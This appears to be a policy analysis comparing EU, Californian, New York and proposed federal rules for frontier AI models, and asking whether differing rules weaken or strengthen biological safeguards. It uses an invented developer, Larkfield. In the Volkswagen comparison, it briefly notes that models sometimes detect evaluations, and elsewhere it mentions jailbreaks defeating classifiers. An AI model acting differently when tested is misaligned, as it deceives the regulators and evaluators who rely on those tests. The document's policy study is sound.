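Article 39 of the Act allows bodies in countries that have an agreement with the EU to carry out conformity assessments. These assessments cover high-risk AI systems, such as some medical and recruitment tools, but not general-purpose models. The EU would need a new arrangement to formally accept an American biological test in place of one the Code requires.

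### A federal law in place of state laws

Preemption has received far more political attention than the other tools. Congress dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, but the White House continued to pursue preemption. According to CSIS, an executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. Legislative recommendations followed in March 2026, calling for a light national law that would displace existing and future state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, however, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul still signed the RAISE Act a week after the order, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

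On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for what it calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write what the Californian, New York and Illinois laws have in common into federal law and then preempt the states. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, would evaluate the most capable ones before release. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), wrote in July in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states could meanwhile build a "de facto national standard" by passing laws that mirror one another. He named safety frameworks with published risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits as the core, and warned that extra provisions would take resources away from safety.

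Lehane also argued that states should not conduct highly technical reviews that federal experts with access to classified systems could do better. This is convincing for biology, because a useful test of weapons capability may depend on knowing which steps real weapons programmes failed at, and an emergency office in California or a financial regulator in New York is unlikely to know that. This is a good reason for the federal government to run the tests, but a weaker reason to stop California from fining a company that breaks a published promise, which takes ordinary legal work.

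The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed the blueprint provision by provision and found that its main danger was sequencing. Congress can displace state law on the day a bill takes effect, but the tests, definitions and qualified assessors that the federal regime depends on would take years to develop. The institute says agreed methods for evaluating CBRN capability are among those still missing. If Congress displaced state law and created the federal regime at the same time, there could be a period with no working law at either level. The proposed CAISI evaluation also could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline.

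Congress could avoid the gap by making preemption conditional. State duties on biological risk would lapse only once CAISI had published its test methods and had the staff to use them.

Anthropic (2026) set a stricter condition for preemption in its Advanced AI Framework, also published in June. It wants Congress not to preempt state law unless the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in Anthropic's proposal. Preemption would then cover only the functions that Congress had taken over, such as catastrophic-risk testing, and compliance with the federal law would give no immunity from other state claims. This last condition would probably preserve cases like California's public nuisance suit against OpenAI.

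The proposal is stronger than the state laws on most points that matter for biology. It would require risk reports every six months and regular review by an independent evaluator. It would also apply from 10^25 operations, so American law would probably cover Larkfield's smaller variant, which only the EU covers now. But Anthropic would judge a federal law against its own framework, which allows 15 days for incident reports. A federal law could meet that standard and still replace New York's 72-hour deadline with a longer one.

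The most detailed bill is the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. The 269-page draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, it would create federal duties on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent verification (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The Institute for Law & AI reports that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and that Trahan attributed her support to the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos.

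The draft would leave states most of their authority over how companies deploy AI, and American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* questions where development ends and deployment begins. Biological safeguards fall on both sides of that line. Refusal training looks like development because it changes the weights, while an output classifier looks like deployment because it runs only when somebody uses the model. A state might therefore lose its power over refusal training but keep its power over output classifiers, even though a safety framework describes both in the same paragraph.

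If Congress let the preemption expire after three years, the state duties would presumably return, so Larkfield should keep its New York records and crosswalk up to date even while nobody could enforce those duties.

According to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the House Democratic commission on AI objected that the draft did not go far enough. Other critics doubt that Congress will act at all. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July, he said that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass something similar because many of them were "captive to special interests", according to the Daily Herald. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that SB 53 lacks systematic verification. The same complaint would apply to a federal copy, and preemption would stop the states from adding verification themselves.

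By December 2026 Congress had passed none of these proposals. The FRONTIER Act was still a bill, and one of its sponsors had proposed in November to keep more protective state laws, which would turn the act from a ceiling on state requirements into a minimum standard, or floor. Larkfield could replace three state filings with one federal filing under a ceiling, but a floor would add the federal filing and might not remove any of the state ones.

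### How drug inspectors came to rely on each other

The EU and the United States have a long record of mutual recognition in medicines. For years, if a factory in Ireland made pills for both markets, inspectors from both sides would visit it to check much the same things, such as whether staff kept the equipment clean and recorded each batch honestly.

The two sides signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 with an annex on drug manufacturing. They gave themselves three years to decide whether each other's inspectorates were equivalent, did not finish, and never put the annex fully into practice. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearer power to rely on foreign inspections in 2012, and two years later the agencies started again with a more methodical approach:

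1. FDA staff compared each European country's rules for factories with their own.
2. They examined how that country trained its inspectors and handled conflicts of interest, read its inspection reports, and observed audits of the inspectorate at work. The Europeans assessed the FDA in turn.
3. The authorities signed a commitment that let them exchange full inspection reports, including trade secrets.
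4. The FDA recognised countries individually as they passed. The revised annex took effect in November 2017 with eight of them, and the last EU member state followed in July 2019.

Full coverage took 21 years from the first signature, even though both sides already had experienced inspectors and similar rules. The agreement also left out some difficult products at the start, including human vaccines.

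The regulators accept each other's findings that a factory is well run, but either can still inspect a factory itself if it has reason to. Each also decides separately whether to approve a medicine, so it may refuse one even if it comes from a well-run factory.

### Whether the analogy holds for biological tests

The same division would suit AI. Governments would accept each other's measurements but decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. For example, the AI Office could accept an American finding that six of 20 novices completed a stand-in task with Larkfield's model, and still decide that Larkfield's classifier was too weak for that level of risk.

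Recognition would currently save Larkfield very little, because only the EU, of the three jurisdictions, requires an outside biological test, so there is no second test to waive. It would save more if Congress made CAISI's evaluations compulsory. If CAISI and the Code's external evaluator each needed 20 business days with the final checkpoint and could not work at the same time, the second test would add four weeks. At the invented EU revenue of $60 million a year used earlier, that delay would cost Larkfield nearly $5 million in Europe alone. If the two could test at the same time, recognition would save only the cost of one test.

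Biological testers agree much less about what counts as uplift than drug inspectors did about what counts as a clean factory. One institute might give novices a laboratory task and compare them with a group that has no AI, while another might ask experts to grade written plans. Even if both ran the same kind of trial, they might choose different baselines. Two competent institutes could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model, each correct by its own method.

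Trusted inspectors are also scarce, and no US body combines the FDA's roles for AI. CAISI has the scientists but is not a regulator, and it tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. The state offices can receive reports but do not test models. States could not easily negotiate an arrangement with Brussels themselves, because the US Constitution forbids them to make treaties and requires Congress's consent for binding agreements with foreign powers. California's legislature could, however, pass an equivalence clause accepting the Code without an agreement with Brussels.

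Testing capacity would become a problem as the number of models grows. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, or some 57 new models a year. A team of biologists that spent 20 business days on each model could test about 12 a year, so a government would need roughly five such teams, or would have to approve some models based on tests of similar ones. This shortage is a reason for countries to share the work, provided that each trusts the others' teams.

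Inspection results can also go out of date faster for a model than for a factory. A factory that passes in March is probably still clean in June, but a developer can change a model within a week, and even an unchanged model's safeguards can fail when an attacker finds a new jailbreak. Recognition would therefore have to apply to a specific set of weights, identified by its fingerprint, and lapse when the developer materially changed them. Recognition also makes more sense for capability tests than for safeguard tests, because a finding that nobody got past the classifier becomes outdated much sooner.

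Secrecy is easier to arrange, because Article 78 of the AI Act already lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under a suitable confidentiality arrangement. Without one, an American agency would see only Larkfield's public summary, and a sensible regulator would not rely on a biological test it could not read.

As of December 2026, the EU and US do not appear to have announced an agreement to recognise each other's tests of AI models. Their joint trade statement of August 2025 promised mutual recognition of car standards and easier conformity assessment in other industrial sectors, but it did not cover biological or other safety tests of AI models. Lehane describes a different route, a "US-led" global framework built on federal legislation, which leaders of the main AI companies discussed at the G7 in 2026. That legislation does not exist, so the US has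 no settled regime for others to recognise.

### Joint testing and the Frontier Model Forum

The closest equivalent to the FDA's joint visits is joint testing by government AI institutes. In late 2024 the American and British institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, including on biology, and reported their findings together. This gave them valuable practice in working on the same model under the same secrecy rules, but neither government committed to treating the other's results as its own. Both models are also now far behind the frontier.

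A wider network of institutes, including the EU's AI Office, has also run joint exercises. The early rounds tested models' answers in different languages and the behaviour of AI agents in tasks such as fraud and hacking. None of these rounds centred on biological weapons, but they showed that small differences in how testers set up a model could change its score. Drug inspectors spent years removing similar differences.

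CSIS reports that in 2026 CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. These agreements could form the American half of a recognition arrangement, because CAISI could apply the same biological test to most of the leading American models. But a company can decline to renew its agreement, and the AI Office cannot learn from the agreements how CAISI would score a doubtful result.

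The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, works on common methods. It has published taxonomies of biological evaluations and safeguards so that companies can use the same name for the same kind of test, and its members have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. But the companies' differing thresholds show that they have not agreed on a common pass mark, and a regulator could hardly rely on them to inspect one another.

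Shared standards therefore look more attainable than mutual recognition, and they could take effect without a new law. The first of the ten topics in the Californian and New York frameworks is how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practice. If CAISI, the AI Office and the British institute published one protocol for a novice trial, developers would have to address it in their American frameworks, and it would help define the state of the art expected under the Code. European standards bodies could later turn the protocol into a harmonised standard, which would give developers who follow it a presumption of conformity.

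The protocol could set the comparison group, the minimum number of participants, how hard testers must try to draw out the model's abilities, and how they report uncertainty. Each authority could then apply its own threshold for acceptable uplift to the result.

Larkfield can prepare for any of these outcomes in its next contract with an outside evaluator. The contract should let the evaluator give its full report, with the fingerprint of the weights and the raw scores, to more than one government. Otherwise a regulator willing to rely on the test might have to ask for a new one because Larkfield had no right to share the report.

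## Whether differing rules weaken or strengthen biological safeguards

People disagree about whether differing rules weaken or strengthen biological safeguards. Larkfield would have less work if the EU, California and New York accepted each other's rules, but its model would not necessarily be safer.

To test either claim, suppose attackers send Larkfield's model the same 1,000 harmful requests under two arrangements, first with several differing sets of rules governing the model, then with a single set of about the same average strictness. Differing rules weaken safeguards if the model answers more of the requests under the first arrangement, and strengthen them if it answers fewer. If it answers the same number, both claims are wrong. That is quite possible, because none of the Western laws specifies how good a classifier must be.

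Differing rules can be compared fairly only with a single set of rules of similar strictness. They will look harmful compared with everyone following the EU's Code and helpful compared with everyone following SB 53, but either result would only show that strict rules demand more than lenient ones.

### How much the rules differ

CSIS compared nine texts in an analysis covering events to June 2026. Six were American state bills: SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The others were the Code's Safety and Security chapter, the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and a transparency proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators.

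All nine include a safety framework, its publication in at least redacted or summarised form, risk assessment and risk mitigation. They differ in four aspects of scope:

- **Who has duties.** SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only developers. Illinois also covers outside auditors, and SB 1047 would have covered companies that rent out computing power.
- **Which models count.** The EU's compute threshold is lower than the states', and the Commission can designate smaller models.
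- **Which risks count.** The American bills and the Code all cover biological weapons. The Code adds risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation.
- **How much harm counts.** The current American bills require at least 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the EU has no such minimum.

For biology, the most important disagreement is over which models the rules cover. CSIS describes the most widely accepted measures as a "minimum common denominator". It compared only what the rules require, so its comparison can't show whether any developer's classifier improved.

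### Paperwork and the people who do it

Differing rules could weaken safeguards by diverting staff from safety work. Each regime adds documents that someone who understands biology has to write or check. That person has less time to test the model or improve the classifier. Timesheets showing that safety staff did less testing after a law took effect would support this argument. The available figures mostly concern total cost rather than staff time, and most are estimates.

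The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with the strictest draft rules then under negotiation would cost 1.34% of the investment in a model trained with 10^24 operations, and 0.07% for one trained with 10^26. For the larger model, that is about €1.4 million for internal tests, an outside evaluation and documentation. The organisation used cautious assumptions, such as San Francisco salaries, but it was campaigning for stricter rules, and the final Act differs from that draft.

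Rinehart (2025), a critic of regulation, also arrived at fairly small estimates of the compliance work. *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* used several language models to estimate the hours required by the RAISE bill of June 2025. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. They were not based on compliance records, and that version of the bill required outside audits, which the final act does not.

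The US Commerce Department estimated that a proposed reporting rule for advanced models would take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that industry groups called this far too low. Official estimates can be wrong in either direction. A federal audit office found that one agency had underestimated a cost by as much as $270 million, and that another estimate was more than 12 million hours too high.

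Other estimates are larger. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats estimates that the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports a German government estimate of about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year for a high-risk system. The duties for high-risk systems differ from those for general-purpose models. Estimates can also change when others repeat them. CEPS (2021) complained that another group had misleadingly recombined figures from CEPS's cost study.

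Fortune's *Politicians claim regulation hurts small businesses* (2024) reports data on American businesses in general. Regulatory tasks account for up to 3.3% of labour costs at the average establishment. Firms with around 500 employees spend about 47% more per employee on these tasks than small firms and 18% more than large ones, so mid-sized AI developers might also bear the heaviest burden.

The argument depends on who does the work, which none of these estimates covers. Even 2,810 hours would hardly affect Larkfield's safeguards if lawyers did all the work, but ten biologists doing it would lose about 14% of their working year.

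### One text for several regulators

A developer that can be penalised for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise little. If it uses the same text for every regulator, its lawyers may choose the weakest wording that all the regulators will accept, and staff may then do no more than the text requires. If this is right, promises should weaken faster once the laws apply, mostly at companies with several regulators.

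The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest recent assessment of the frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, but the index concludes that the frameworks have "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to stop a release. Anthropic's framework got the highest grade, a B−.

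The reviewers considered Meta's framework inadequate for chemical and biological risks. No company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models in the index. The institute campaigns for stronger AI safety measures. The reviewers relied mainly on what companies disclosed, so a low grade may partly reflect secrecy.

The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Some of the new conditions depended on what competitors did. This suggests that competition contributed more to these changes than differences between laws did.

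*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examined how individual promises changed across twelve pairs of successive frameworks. Of the changes to existing promises, 75% weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. That share falls to just under half if the 173 promises companies added are also counted as changes. This fits the Future of Life Institute's finding that frameworks grew longer without becoming much more binding.

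The timing doesn't support the argument about common wording. Weakenings made up 78% of the changes to existing promises in revisions before SB 53 took effect, and 72% in later ones. With only twelve pairs, the drop means little, but there is no sign that the law accelerated the weakening. The study is also limited for this purpose because it covers all severe risks, not only biological ones, a Claude model did much of the initial coding, and no second person coded the changes independently.

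Zhu also found that companies' own explanations did not clearly identify 64% of the important changes. Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of improvements. California and the EU both require an explanation when a framework changes, but neither requires a list of every changed promise. A regulator who read only the explanation could easily miss that a developer had dropped a promise to test its biological classifier.

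### Models that fall between the rules

An attacker needs only one capable model with weak safeguards. If different rules cover different models, some models may not be covered by any of them, and developers may arrange their work to avoid being covered. *Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that high compliance costs combined with heavy fines encourage companies to follow the letter of the AI Act while avoiding as much of its substance as they can.

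The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2025 that SB 53's compute threshold would not cover DeepSeek's easily jailbroken models. A single law shared by all jurisdictions would not cover them either if it used the same threshold.

Differing thresholds can narrow the gap in coverage, because a lower threshold in one jurisdiction can cover models that higher thresholds elsewhere miss. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that, in May 2026, three models had used more than 10^26 operations and around fifteen had used between 10^25 and 10^26. Under the compute thresholds alone, only the EU's heavier duties would apply to those fifteen. These counts are rough because outsiders often have to estimate a developer's compute use.

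The gap between the Western regimes and China's is more serious. China does not require its filing tests to cover biology, and the Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had published no safety framework. It found none from the French company Mistral either, although Mistral signed the Code. Mistral may have given the AI Office an unpublished framework.

### The strictest rule as a worldwide floor

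Differing rules could strengthen safeguards if one jurisdiction's rules are stricter than the others' and developers find it easier to follow them everywhere. The best evidence of this would be a case where a developer tightened a biological classifier for one regulator and then kept the stricter setting for all its users.

So far the evidence concerns documents. The Code, unlike SB 53, requires a changelog with each framework update. Anthropic wrote its compliance framework for California first, yet the document now has a changelog describing four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Zhu points out that readers can't check the changelog because Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions.

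CSIS doubts that this kind of similarity comes from the Brussels effect. It argues that the American and European rules developed together, with many of the same companies, academics and campaigners involved in both. For example, the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani helped lead a working group on the Code and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned. If CSIS is right, similar frameworks do not by themselves show that the strictest rule spread.

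California's vehicle emission standards are an older case with better data. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* compares SB 53 to them because they effectively became national benchmarks. The federal Clean Air Act lets California set its own limits with federal permission and lets other states adopt those limits in place of the federal ones, which more than a dozen have done.

Carsten Warneke and colleagues reported in 2012 that organic pollutants from vehicles in Los Angeles air had fallen by about 98% since 1960, even though drivers were burning roughly three times as much fuel. Federal rules and better engines contributed to the drop along with California's rules. Still, people could measure the improvement in the air, which is much stronger evidence than a longer compliance document.

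The comparison with vehicle emission rules fails for AI. An emission standard sets a limit that an inspector can check at the exhaust pipe, but SB 53 sets no limit on how often a model may help an attacker. Regulators can measure air pollution every day, whereas biological attacks are so rare that several years without one would prove little about whether the rules work. States can also choose only between California's vehicle limits and the federal government's, but each state can write its own AI laws.

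A strict state can set a minimum standard for other states only while federal law allows it, and that permission can end. In June 2025, Congress and President Trump revoked federal permission for California's newest vehicle rules, and California sued.

### A second regulator looking at the same model

Cars also show how a second regulator can help. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported that Volkswagen diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in official tests. California's air regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency investigated, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software detected tests and reduced emissions only during them. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, most of them in Europe, where authorities had approved them.

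A developer's biological tests could miss a weakness because models sometimes notice that they are being evaluated. The AI Office sees more of the test evidence than the states do, so it might find a weakness that the states missed. But that would help Californians only if the developer fixed the model or its classifiers everywhere.

No public case of this kind appears to exist for biology. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows the value of a second review, but SecureBio is an outside tester, not a regulator, and a single set of rules could also require outside testing. Having several regulators may even reduce scrutiny if each assumes another has checked the biological safeguards.

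### States copying each other

If a state tries a new rule and it works, other states can copy it. Supporting this argument would require an example of legislators adopting another state's rule after seeing evidence that it improved safeguards.

States have copied each other. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) says the two laws have "identical scopes", apart from a few additional qualifiers in New York. According to CSIS, the RAISE Act and the Massachusetts bill moved quickly towards SB 53 once California settled on a less controversial text. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act also borrows ideas from the states, including a system of independent verification organisations that Virginia and Connecticut recently enacted.

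New York amended its act to match California's SB 53 less than three months after SB 53 took effect, before anyone could know whether it worked.

The amendments also removed some of New York's stricter rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation had praised an earlier version for requiring reasonable safeguards and barring developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Under SB 53, by contrast, a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a deployed model has no statutory duty to reduce it. If New York had kept its original rule, a developer with a very weak biological classifier could have faced a legal barrier to releasing its model there.

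California's legislators added a third-party audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and the RAISE Act also lost its audit requirement. CSIS attributes the removals largely to industry opposition. Illinois kept its requirement, so other states could eventually learn from the results, but the first audits will not come before 2028.

### What changed in the safeguards, and when

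Companies revise their documents when a law takes effect because they have to. For the safeguards themselves, the dates suggest a different cause.

| Date | Law | Biological safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards |
| July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology and adds safeguards |
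| August 2025 | EU duties begin | |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | |
| April 2026 | | OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind only to vetted American organisations |
| June 2026 | | Anthropic launches Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the EU duties | By now, Anthropic has retrained the classifier to block far fewer legitimate queries |

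Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025, before either the EU duties or California's SB 53 applied. Both companies were following voluntary policies that tied safeguards to a model's capabilities. SB 53 therefore deserves little credit for those changes. The EU rules deserve slightly more, because the AI Act became law in 2024 and companies had seen drafts of the Code, so they may have acted partly in anticipation.

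The changes in 2026 are harder to interpret. Models became much better at biology during the same months, which gave developers a reason to add safeguards whatever the law required. Some changes also made access easier for legitimate researchers, so a looser filter does not necessarily mean a law failed.

A law can also help by keeping an existing safeguard in place. A developer that might have quietly switched off an expensive classifier may keep it because California can penalise a broken promise. The developer would not announce that decision, so counting only new safeguards understates the law's benefit.

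External assessments do not yet show whether differing rules weaken or strengthen biological safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the effectiveness of safety frameworks uncertain and says external assessments of whether developers follow them remain limited. Its reasons include scarce public information and the lack of standardised audits.

Researchers could get better evidence from New York, because the RAISE Act has a fixed start date of 1 January 2027. In December 2026, they could test how well several models resist the same safe stand-ins for harmful biological requests, then repeat the test every three months. They should include models the act does not cover and record each model's biological capability, so that they can separate the law's effect from the effect of a model being more dangerous.

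They could also repeat the assessment in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which dates from just before SB 53 took effect. If the frameworks scored higher but the models were no better at resisting misuse, the laws would have improved the documents without improving the safeguards.

### A judgement on each mechanism

| Mechanism | Judgement | Evidence that could change it |
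|---|---|---|
| Paperwork takes staff away from biological safeguards | Untested | Records of how safety staff spent their time before and after a law |
| One text for several regulators lowers promises | Unsupported | Promises weakening faster after a law, mainly at companies with several regulators |
| Gaps between regimes leave some models with weak safeguards | Supported, though one law could leave the same gaps | Uncovered models resisting attacks as well as covered ones |
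| The strictest rule sets a worldwide floor | Supported for documents, untested for classifiers | A developer tightening a classifier worldwide after one regulator's request |
| Several regulators catch what one misses | Untested for biology | One authority finding a biological weakness that another had missed |
| States try out rules that others copy | Supported for copying, untested for better safeguards | Other states adopting audits because Illinois's had found real faults |

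The case that differing rules strengthen safeguards is slightly better, mainly because EU rules cover models and risks that American state laws leave out. It is still weak, since none of this evidence shows that a biological classifier improved because regulators disagreed.

The case for a common rule depends heavily on which rule governments choose. New York made compliance simpler for developers when it aligned its law with California's, but it gave up a rule against releasing models with unreasonable risks. A common rule based on the Code's outside testing could improve biological safeguards in America, while one based on SB 53 would probably weaken Europe's requirements.
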